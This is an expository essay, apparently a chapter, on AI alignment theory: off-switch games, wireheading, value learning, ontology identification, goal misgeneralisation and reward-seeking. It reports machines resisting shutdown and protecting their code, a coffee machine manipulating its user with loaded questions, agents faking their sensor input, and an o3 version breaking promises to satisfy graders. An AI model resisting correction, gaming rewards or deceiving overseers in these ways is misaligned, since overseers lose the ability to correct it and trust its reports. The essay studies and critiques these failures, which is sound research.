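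Defenders reply that a machine that has learned what people want should sometimes refuse to be switched off, just as the car should ignore the toddler. If Ana's hand slips and hits the switch while the machine is putting out a kitchen fire, she would want it to carry on. They also point out that behaviour never fully identifies a person's reward, so a machine that reasons correctly won't become certain of it.

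This second reply is weaker than it looks, because pressing the switch is also behaviour. If two explanations of Ana's behaviour predict the same presses, as those with β = 1 and β = −1 would, a press can't help the machine choose between them. Its doubt about which is correct then gives it no reason to wait for her to act.

The first reply holds if the machine's beliefs are correct, but critics want an off switch mainly in case they are wrong, because they doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that ends up with the correct preferences. Whether full updating is a serious objection therefore depends on how far one trusts the machine's prior and its initial model of the person.

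### Errors in the machine's assumptions

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) assumes that both players know the distribution from which the value of the act is drawn. A real machine gets its distribution from programmers, who can make mistakes.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single sign error makes a machine disregard what a person tells it. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and the person knows which. One machine in ten has a programming error and computes 2 + 52θ instead. It calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute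 at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Adding an off switch after the risky action doesn't help. The faulty machine treats a shutdown order as evidence about θ, but ignores the order because it believes that carrying on is good for either value of θ. The theorem about deferring doesn't cover this case because it assumes the machine's beliefs are correct.

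If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to stop when told, the person can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which the switch operates. Carey tries two repairs for a machine that can. A generous reward for shutdown makes even the working machine switch itself off. A reward exactly equal to what the machine would have expected from continuing removes its reason to resist the switch once it is in that situation, but it will still avoid the situation if doing so brings even a slight benefit, such as spare parts.

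Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed another safeguard, in which the machine obeys for a trial period and keeps deferring if its model predicts the person's orders badly. Carey shows how this can fail too. Suppose Ana's machine can't tell decaf from ordinary coffee. She orders decaf every morning during the trial, and each time the machine records that it correctly predicted "coffee". When the trial ends, it stops deferring to her and starts serving her ordinary coffee.

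A wrong model of the person can also remove the guarantee. If Ana never errs about the beans, deferring to her is worth 3. But if the machine believes she errs half the time, it values deferring at only 0.5 and throws the beans away at once, which is worth 1.

Carey wants a small shutdown module that is simple enough for its designers to verify and still works when the prior or the reward function is wrong. He doesn't conclude that engineers should abandon assistance games, and he thinks it feasible to describe such a system within that framework. The module would be a sensible addition, but an engineer who installed it would be conceding the critics' point, because they would be relying on the module rather than on the machine's uncertainty in the cases where the switch matters most.

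### Finding a solution

Even with the right assumptions, the game is hard to solve. The time needed to solve a cooperative game in which each player has private information generally grows doubly exponentially with the game's size. Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that they have a best solution in which both players need to track only the state and the machine's belief about θ. This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a single-agent problem in which part of the state is hidden.

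The converted problem is still large, because each move has to specify what the person would do under every possible θ. With two actions and 20 candidate values of θ, there are 2²⁰ such plans, more than a million, for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor without losing the best solution, and allowed for people who aren't perfectly rational. But researchers continued to work with small grids and a handful of goals.

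Laidlaw and colleagues used a game based on Minecraft in which a person and an assistant build a house from blocks. Only the person can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The person and the assistant each gain 1 point for every correct change to a block and lose 1 point for every incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action from what has happened so far. The algorithm then uses those predictions to search possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

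The assistant also needs a model of how people build. Models in which people act rationally, or rationally with Boltzmann noise, predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from a model that combined imitation of real players with some planning. A person simulated by that model needed 245 actions to build alone and 179 with the AssistanceZero assistant, which built about 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only about four actions.

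Sixteen people then built houses alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper. They rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When somebody removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them.

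These results answer the objection that assistance games work only in toy problems. The experiments don't test the harder parts of serving Ana, because each participant received a complete plan to build. The plan gave them a definite goal that didn't change, and the experimenters could score each block against it.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models. Messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by deceiving the simulated user, because the judge would have the real task description. But the judge would have to interpret a goal written in prose, which is as open to misreading as the word "insists" in the instructions for Ana's machine.

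### Guarantees from 2026

Two papers from July 2026 prove that players can do well in certain assistance games without enormous computation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats for T rounds, with a new θ each round. The person acts, the assistant responds without seeing θ, and both receive the reward.

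Suppose Ana's machine has two buttons and a dozen drinks, and her mood varies from day to day. The players have to settle what each button should produce and which one she should press in each mood. A second drink is useful only on days when the first doesn't suit her, so each new option adds less than it would alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use these diminishing returns to design algorithms that, in the long run, achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as √T if the players agree on a code beforehand, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

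The guarantee holds only if Ana also follows an algorithm, which she is unlikely to do. It lets her preferences change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins. This excludes cases where the machine coaxes her into liking caffeine. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what can be learned when preferences respond to earlier rounds. Their assistant also sees the reward after each round, whereas a machine in a real kitchen would have to infer it from seeing Ana drink, smile or complain.

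*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) looks at games in which a single action can reveal the whole goal. In one game, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have stacked two blocks. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person moves first, and the robot gives shape A a probability of 0.2.

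She wants shape A, so she puts a block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she is acting as if she were alone. Someone building shape B could equally well start with either block, so she would start at the side half the time. The probability of shape A therefore rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 0.33,

and the robot puts a block on top, completing shape B. If she had started on top, the robot would have been sure she wanted shape B and finished it. With any starting probability for shape A below one third, she can't get the robot to build it, however rational it takes her to be.

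A robot reasons differently if it expects her to teach. Someone who wanted shape B would have started on top, since she loses nothing by doing so and it leaves no doubt. Starting at the side means she wants shape A, so the robot adds the second block there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever this reasoning gives every goal its own signal without any loss, it yields the best solution to the whole game. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

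The robot can still misread someone who isn't trying to teach. A person who wants shape B and happens to start at the side will get shape A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that their robot at least leaves the person in control, because she can get either shape by choosing the right action. That is an advantage over the other robot, provided she knows the convention. Their demonstration uses players whose actions are calculated, in this one example, so it doesn't show whether people would learn the convention.

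### Which machines are playing the game

An assistance game defines a problem whose solution is the best pair of policies. Ana's engineer also needs to know whether the machine on the counter is solving that problem, and the definition gives no way to test this.

No machine in the Minecraft experiments had the best policy, so requiring it would be too strict. Requiring only that engineers trained the machine on the shared reward would be too lax, because that would include the assistant that placed hardly any blocks. The definition also doesn't require the machine to hold a belief about the goal and consult it. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran AssistanceZero without its search, so that it chose each action directly, without using its explicit prediction of the house. The simulated person needed 158 actions with either version. Someone who watched only the construction couldn't tell which version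 was working out what the person wanted, or whether the difference matters.

The definition also assumes that a θ exists for the machine to learn, which the gaps in Ana's preferences and her changes of mind put in doubt. It further assumes that the θ in the machine's calculations is about her. In the Minecraft game, the experimenters ensured this by loading the plan each participant saw into the program that kept the score, but nobody can load Ana's preferences into her coffee machine.

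## Tying the goal to the real person and the real world

Since nobody can load Ana's preferences into the machine, its goal has to refer to them in some other way. A formal goal is a function of variables in a model, but the intended purpose concerns Ana herself and what is actually in her cup. Suppose the engineer mounts a camera above the counter, and software turns Ana's expression into a score from 0 to 1, labelled "satisfaction". The machine acts to make the score as high as possible. When it serves her well, the score averages 0.8, because some mornings she is tired. If it tapes a photograph of Ana laughing over the lens, the score is 1 every morning and Ana gets nothing. The photograph is the better option under the formal goal, which depends only on the score and not on its label.

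### A machine that controls its own sensors

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this kind of self-deception in idealised agents with unlimited computing power. They gave each agent a *delusion box*, a device between the world and its sensors that runs any program the agent chooses. One agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations. Let p be the probability it assigns to having a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box can show a reward of 1 for ever. Not using it is worth at most

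p r̄ + (1 − p),

which generously assumes perfect rewards in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when p > 1/(2 − r̄). With r̄ = 0.8, as in the kitchen, that is when it is 83% sure of having one.

A second agent, whose goal is to observe a certain sequence of events, uses the box if faking the sequence is quicker than bringing it about. A third, whose goal is to predict its observations correctly, programs the box to show something monotonous. Only an agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box, because it can't learn about the world from a program it wrote itself. But seeking knowledge isn't the goal Ana wants her coffee machine to have.

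Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can lose that reward only if its program changes. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Ana's machine would no longer need Ana, but it would have a reason to stop her from reinstalling its software. Ring and Orseau present most of these results as arguments, not theorems.

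The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. A machine that predicts the photograph will leave Ana without coffee then gives that plan a low value. But the model has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. The engineer also has to specify which variable in the model represents Ana's satisfaction. If the machine learned that variable from camera scores, those scores fit "Ana is content" and "the camera records a contented face" equally well, because nobody had yet covered the lens.

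### Learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that is unsure which utility function it should serve. *Value learners & wireheading* describes his rule: the agent considers every history of observations and actions that might follow from its choice, and judges each by the utility functions that would be probable if that history came about. In symbols,

value(a) = Σ P(h | a) Σ P(U | h) U(h),

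where the first sum runs over histories h and the second over utility functions U. A history in which the machine covers the lens includes the act of covering it, so a sensible rule for P(U | h) would ignore the scores that follow.

If that rule is poor, it gives the machine a reason to influence what it learns. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want help quitting coffee or to want a cup. The machine can score 0.4 at helping her quit and 1 at getting her coffee. If it asks her neutrally and acts on the answer, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. It could instead ask, "You deserve a coffee, don't you?", to which she always says yes. If the rule treats that yes as proof that she wants coffee, the machine expects to score 1 by asking the loaded question, so it chooses that question over the neutral one.

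If the rule treats the forced answer as uninformative, both possibilities stay at 50%. Assuming coffee is worth nothing to an Ana who wants to quit, pouring it is then worth only 0.5, so the neutral question is better. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out conditions under which some agents have this incentive and designed an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. An engineer who removes the incentive still has to specify which events count as evidence about Ana.

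### Values about things in Ana's head

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that it is hard even to say what the machine should learn. He idealises the person as a perfect Bayesian reasoner who maximises expected utility, which sets aside the problem of human biases. Most variables in such a person's model of the world are *latent*, meaning that she infers them and never observes them directly. For example, Ana sees a smile and infers that her flatmate is happy. The person's utility depends on the true values of these latent variables, not on her estimates of them, so Ana wants her flatmate to be happy and not merely to look happy to her.

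But some latent variables may match nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. Or suppose Ana likes tea because she thinks it flushes "toxins" out of her body. The machine's model contains caffeine, water and kidneys, but nothing that behaves like her toxins. The machine will make bad predictions if it plans with her model, but her wish may have no meaning in the machine's own model. The *pointers problem* is to find which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to those in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means.

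Asking Ana to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures from possible worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI learns to rank worlds with unreported massacres above those. Watching Ana's choices doesn't work either, because she may care about strangers her actions will never affect, and no choice of hers can reveal how much. In this case, her behaviour doesn't determine her values even though the engineer knows exactly how she reasons.

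There is some hope of solving the problem, because some concepts pick out real patterns. Anyone who examines one tree, even an alien with a very different model of the world, learns something about other trees. The toxins don't exist, but one could ask what Ana would want if she learned that. She might decide that she cared about feeling well, or she might stop caring. This is a sensible way to treat her wish, but it relies again on a hypothetical, better-informed Ana, whose preferences nobody can observe.

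### Carrying a goal into a new model

A machine that learns may also replace the model in which its goal was defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as basic objects, which would leave the goal undefined. He calls this an ontological crisis, because an *ontology* is the set of things a model contains.

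His method looks for a map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by translating it and applying its old utility function. The map may be uncertain, assigning a new state partly to one old state and partly to another. To find it, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the opposite direction, and requires each model to simulate the other. For every action x,

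ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁,

and the same must hold with the models exchanged. T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are tables of where action x leads in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ are tables of what the agent sees in each state. The first condition means that translating a state into the old model, acting there and translating back should give the right prediction. The method chooses the maps that make the total Kullback–Leibler divergence as small as possible.

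In his example, an agent in a corridor can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, and it believes the corridor has four cells. Then it discovers there are five.

- *The ends.* Only the fifth new cell looks like the right end, and only the fourth old cell does. Translating one into the other costs nothing. A map that did so with only half its weight would add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the divergence for that sight alone.
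- *The cells beside the ends.* The second new cell looks like neither end, and a step left from it leads to the left end. The second old cell behaves in the same way. The fourth new cell likewise matches the third old one.
- *The middle cell.* A step either way from the third new cell leads to another inner cell. No old cell behaves like that, so the computed map splits it, 0.503 to the second old cell and 0.496 to the third.

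The translated goal gives the new right end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope. If the goal had instead been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.503. The middle cell may deserve half credit or none, depending on why anyone wanted the agent in the second cell, and we can't learn that from the structure of the corridor.

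De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. His program found several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method also needs both models written out as tables. Nobody has such a table for Ana, and her model may change. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that living agents typically have no representation of the world independent of their goals. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, but the signal hardly matters when the same person is hailing a taxi.

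### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015) devised a thought experiment in which these problems can't be blamed on the vagueness of human wishes. The task is to write a program that would, with unlimited computing power, make as much diamond as physically possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The program's score also depends on how long the atoms stay bonded.

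The obvious starting point is AIXI, the mathematical ideal on which Ring and Orseau based their agents. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. Its designer knows what each program's output means, because the output predicts what the webcam will show. But *Ontology identification* points out that there is no general rule for looking inside an arbitrary program and counting the diamonds. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would only lead it to put pictures in front of its webcam.

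Suppose the designer therefore allows only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms, which are easy to count. The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation still open to it is that its webcam is connected to a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains this computer, and gives no value to diamonds in ours.

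A person would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, but *Ontology identification* reports no known formula for this step. The step can also involve a value judgement. A designer who had never heard of isotopes would not have said whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. If the agent's goal describes its programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and the agent can find only quantum fields, it can't simply ask them either.

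In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) suggests defining the reward on a coarse model that leaves most of how the world works unspecified. Every detailed hypothesis must then include a translation back into the coarse model. Nuclear physics could be one such hypothesis, with nuclei of six protons translated as "carbon". However, an arbitrary coarse model restricts what the agent can expect to see, and the real world may not fit those restrictions. Kosoy therefore looks for coarse models that are compatible with any observations, and has found some. Even with one of these, someone has to choose how to translate carbon-14.

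### Finding Ana in the physics

Diamond at least has a chemical definition, and Ana has none. Kosoy's larger proposal is to define the user by her place in the world's causal structure. She first called it PreDCA, for "precursor detection, classification and assistance", and later computational superimitation. It builds on Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory in which hypotheses describe both the physical world and the results of computations. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the world would have been different had the program's output been different. For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine would do the following:

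1. Find the programs that the universe runs, and pick out the agents among them with a measure of goal-directed intelligence.
2. Identify the user. The original version looked for *precursors*, agents that could have prevented the machine from existing. The 2023 version looks for the agent in the tightest causal loop with the machine when it starts up. Ana can see everything it displays, and it can see much of what she does.
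3. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
4. Infer the user's utility function from her program as it was before the machine began to influence her.

It would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility, calculating utility under each hypothesis with the utility function of the user in that hypothesis. Covering the lens with a photograph would achieve nothing, because the goal refers to the program that is Ana, not to her image. Coaxing her wouldn't help either, because only her past self's wishes count. The drawback is that it would judge everything by Ana's initial wishes, unless those include being free to change her mind.

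The proposal assumes that Ana has something close enough to a utility function. Kosoy answers that "aligned" and "safe" make sense only in a model where people have fairly definite values, just as astronomers usefully speak of the sun's centre of mass although the sun has no exact edge. This is a fair defence of idealising Ana, but a machine that has to choose between her quitting coffee and her keeping it can't treat the difference as a minor imprecision. The method also requires that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour determine its utility function nearly uniquely. Kosoy's conjecture to this effect proved false as worded, though other versions may hold.

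On Kosoy's criterion, an aligned machine maximises the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. A machine that starts from Ana's beliefs and sees more evidence can still find out that there are no toxins. But the criterion also assumes that the machine and Ana would reach similar conclusions from shared evidence, which Kosoy conjectures for agents that reason in the way her theory describes. People may not be such agents. The scheme also requires that no other agent is in the room at startup. If Ana's flatmate is there too, the machine may serve the flatmate instead, or a mixture of the two. In 2023 the scheme was an informal specification without an algorithm.

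### Whether the machine already knows what she means

Many engineers would find all this unnecessary. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss coffee, resolutions and regret. These engineers would say that if Ana asks the model "help me quit", it already has the relevant concepts, and her words are enough to pick them out. They would add that nobody has to search an arbitrary program for diamonds if the program can answer questions about diamonds.

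Developers' practice offers some support, since Anthropic's 2026 constitution and the 2025 audit by Ahmed and colleagues both relied on models to understand rules written in ordinary prose. Wentworth's own research plan, *The Plan* (2025), also depends on concepts inside the machine. He intends to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's search towards it. He doesn't think the problem has gone away, since the plan first requires a better understanding of agency and abstraction.

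This evidence suggests that systems trained on human text are unlikely to resemble the alien model, which has no concept like coffee. It is weaker evidence that their concepts match human ones closely enough to optimise. In the audit, the judges sometimes failed answers that followed a rule's intent. A model would also agree with people on ordinary mornings if its concept were "what people would call satisfied" instead of "satisfied".

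The cases that could separate them are unusual. An engineer could put a photograph over the lens of the kitchen camera and check whether the model's internal estimate of Ana's contentment follows Ana or the photograph. An engineer could also search for the morning that the model rates highest and ask people what they think of it. If they found it bizarre or horrible, the model's concept would differ from theirs, even though both go by the same word. Similarly, a reward model's highest scores can be its worst mistakes. New discoveries that split an old concept, as isotopes split the concept of carbon, would test whether the model extends the concept in a way that people accept.

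Passing such tests would show that the machine has a concept of what Ana wants, but its goal might still be something else. If training rewarded it whenever she pressed an approval button, it could understand her perfectly and use that understanding to get the button pressed.

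## What training on a goal gives the machine

The engineer put an approval button on Ana's machine to train it. Each press made the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and after some months it reliably made drinks she approved of. It is natural to say that the machine now has the purpose its engineer trained it for. This bases the machine's purpose on its history, and some philosophers hold that history is what gives a thing its purpose.

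### Functions from selection

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing has the function of doing Z if it is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. In 1984 Ruth Millikan gave a fuller account, in which a thing's function is roughly whatever its ancestors did that explains why copies of them exist today. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts pumped. The account allows for failure, which Beer's maxim did not, and it doesn't require anyone to have intended the function.

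Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models fit accounts of this kind. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, in whichever direction reduces its error. The resulting weights are there because of what they do. Unlike mutations, these adjustments are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this does not matter, because evolution and training both set a standard for what counts as working normally. Evolution also favours some organisms over others, while training usually alters a single network, much as learning alters an animal. Wright's formula covers both cases, but Millikan's account, as I described it in terms of ancestors and copies, would have to be broadened somewhat to cover training.

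Goldstein and Levinstein use selection as one of five tests of whether a model represents the world, and conclude that language models do well on all five. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers used the model's internal activity to train a separate program, which misread the state of a square only 1.7% of the time. When they edited that activity to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

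A machine can represent something without having a goal about it. Othello-GPT learned to continue lists of moves, and it could track the board perfectly without being disposed to win. Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether a system has desires as a separate question from what it represents. They say the answer depends on whether the system has stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence on language models inconclusive.

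### Flies or small dark dots

Frogs pose a well-known difficulty for selection-based accounts. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, but also at small dark pellets that move past it. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were edible insects, so the function of the snap could be to catch flies or to catch small dark moving things. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if the function is to catch flies, but not if it is to catch small dark moving things. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine which function the snap has, because snapping at either would have fed the same ancestors.

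Philosophers disagree on the answer. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects, because their function is to respond to those features. Millikan holds that they represent food, because the toad's snap had to catch food for the animal to benefit.

The same difficulty arises for a machine trained on approval. Suppose that throughout training, Ana pressed the button exactly when a drink was good for her. The goals "get the button pressed" and "make drinks that are good for Ana" then fit the machine's history equally well. Training uses only the rewards the machine actually received, so two reward functions that agree on every step it took produce the same weights, given the same random numbers. An engineer who meant to reward approval would therefore have built the same machine as one who meant to reward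 good drinks.

Millikan's solution to the frog's case doesn't clearly help the engineer. Flies fed the frog because they were nutritious, not because they were dark. But pressing the button changed the machine's weights whether or not the drink did Ana any good, which suggests that the machine's function is to get the button pressed. A defender of Millikan could reply that the engineer installed the button because approval usually indicates a good drink, so Ana's benefit is also part of the explanation. Both explanations are true, and the weights don't show which one should determine the machine's purpose. If Ana sometimes approves of bad drinks during training, training favours getting her approval over benefiting her.

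### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments can separate goals that coincided in training. In the best-known example, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall.

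The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system remains capable in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners failed differently, because it scored well on a badly chosen reward, whereas the CoinRun program scored badly on a correct one.

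"Run to the end" is ambiguous, since the program might have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the character could pass through. The character kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the program also had a critic, a component that estimated how much reward was still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the character passed the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. One part of the program therefore behaved as if the goal were to move right, while another gave the highest value to being at the wall.

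In another experiment, a program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the learning method.

More varied training can help. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), programs that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes favouring training levels where the program's regret is high. Programs that did badly in that study scored high on the unintended goal, which the researchers had never used in training, so they were pursuing something else rather than failing through incompetence.

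Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such unintended goals follow any pattern. They trained 108 programs to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve learned one target, and the other 96 learned one and then had a second stage of training. They then put each program in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

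Training had not covered most of these choices, yet they were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and used the Boltzmann formula to predict each program's choices from those scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what happened with the yellow gem.

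The order of training also mattered. After the second stage, programs kept some preference for features of their first target, even when the second target didn't share them. If both targets were crosses, the preference for crosses grew stronger, and the programs learned less about the second target's colour. These are small networks in simple mazes, but companies also train language models in stages. If order has the same effect there, a model's latest training objective is a poor guide to its goals unless one also knows the earlier objectives.

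### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

An engineer might still expect that a machine trained on reward will at least pursue reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this confuses what changes a machine with what the machine aims at. Suppose Ana's machine either rinses its pipes or idles each night, and she rewards it with 1 for rinsing and 0 for idling. A single number θ determines its policy:

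P(rinse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)).

A simple reinforcement-learning rule updates θ after each rinse by

θ ← θ + reward × (1 − P(rinse)).

If θ starts at 0, the machine rinses half the time. After one rewarded rinse, θ is 0.5 and the probability of rinsing is 0.62. After another, θ is 0.88 and the probability is 0.71. Idling earns no reward and leaves θ unchanged. The reward appears in the rule that updates the machine, but the machine contains only θ. If Ana disconnected the button after training, the machine would go on rinsing.

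Turner argues that something similar happens in large networks, where reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While it does so, its processing is mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens that processing. The robot may later work out that pressing the reward button would also produce reward. But Turner says it has no reason to press the button, because it has no history of acting for the sake of reward. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button could change it into a machine that no longer puts rubbish away.

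One objection is that training selects for machines that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

Another objection is based on theorems that reinforcement learning will eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these theorems don't apply to a learner that never tries some of its options. Similarly, a person who has never taken a drug doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would be.

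These arguments show that reward doesn't have to become a machine's goal. Turner acknowledges that they don't rule it out, and he limits his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the writer Gwern, who maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. An obvious candidate is a planner that predicts the reward of each course of action and picks the one with the highest. Ring and Orseau's idealised agents, which deluded themselves to get reward, were defined to work this way.

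Turner also says he hadn't analysed language models, which learn from text before they receive any reward. The gap is important because such a model has already learned about rewards and how graders give them from that text. If it reasons about what a grader will reward and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning.

### A model that follows the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this happens. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that follows its grader acts the same as one that follows its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers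 gave the model false beliefs about both.

They did this by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy of the model learned that graders reward completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. The documents had to give graders and leadership conflicting wishes because, in earlier trials that described only one party's wishes, models had assumed that the others wanted the same thing.

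In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it later turned out to need to complete its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

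The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed graders rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed they didn't. An engineer who tested only the first case would have thought training had improved its character.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. They also tried it on a model other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted that model's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The o3 result is limited, however, because it comes from a few kinds of task and the invented documents may have had side effects. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below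 its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty.

Turner defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task doesn't meet that definition, because it still does the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a case that comes closer. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Turner's main point, that training on reward doesn't by definition produce a reward-seeker, still holds, but an engineer can no longer assume that a language model won't become one.

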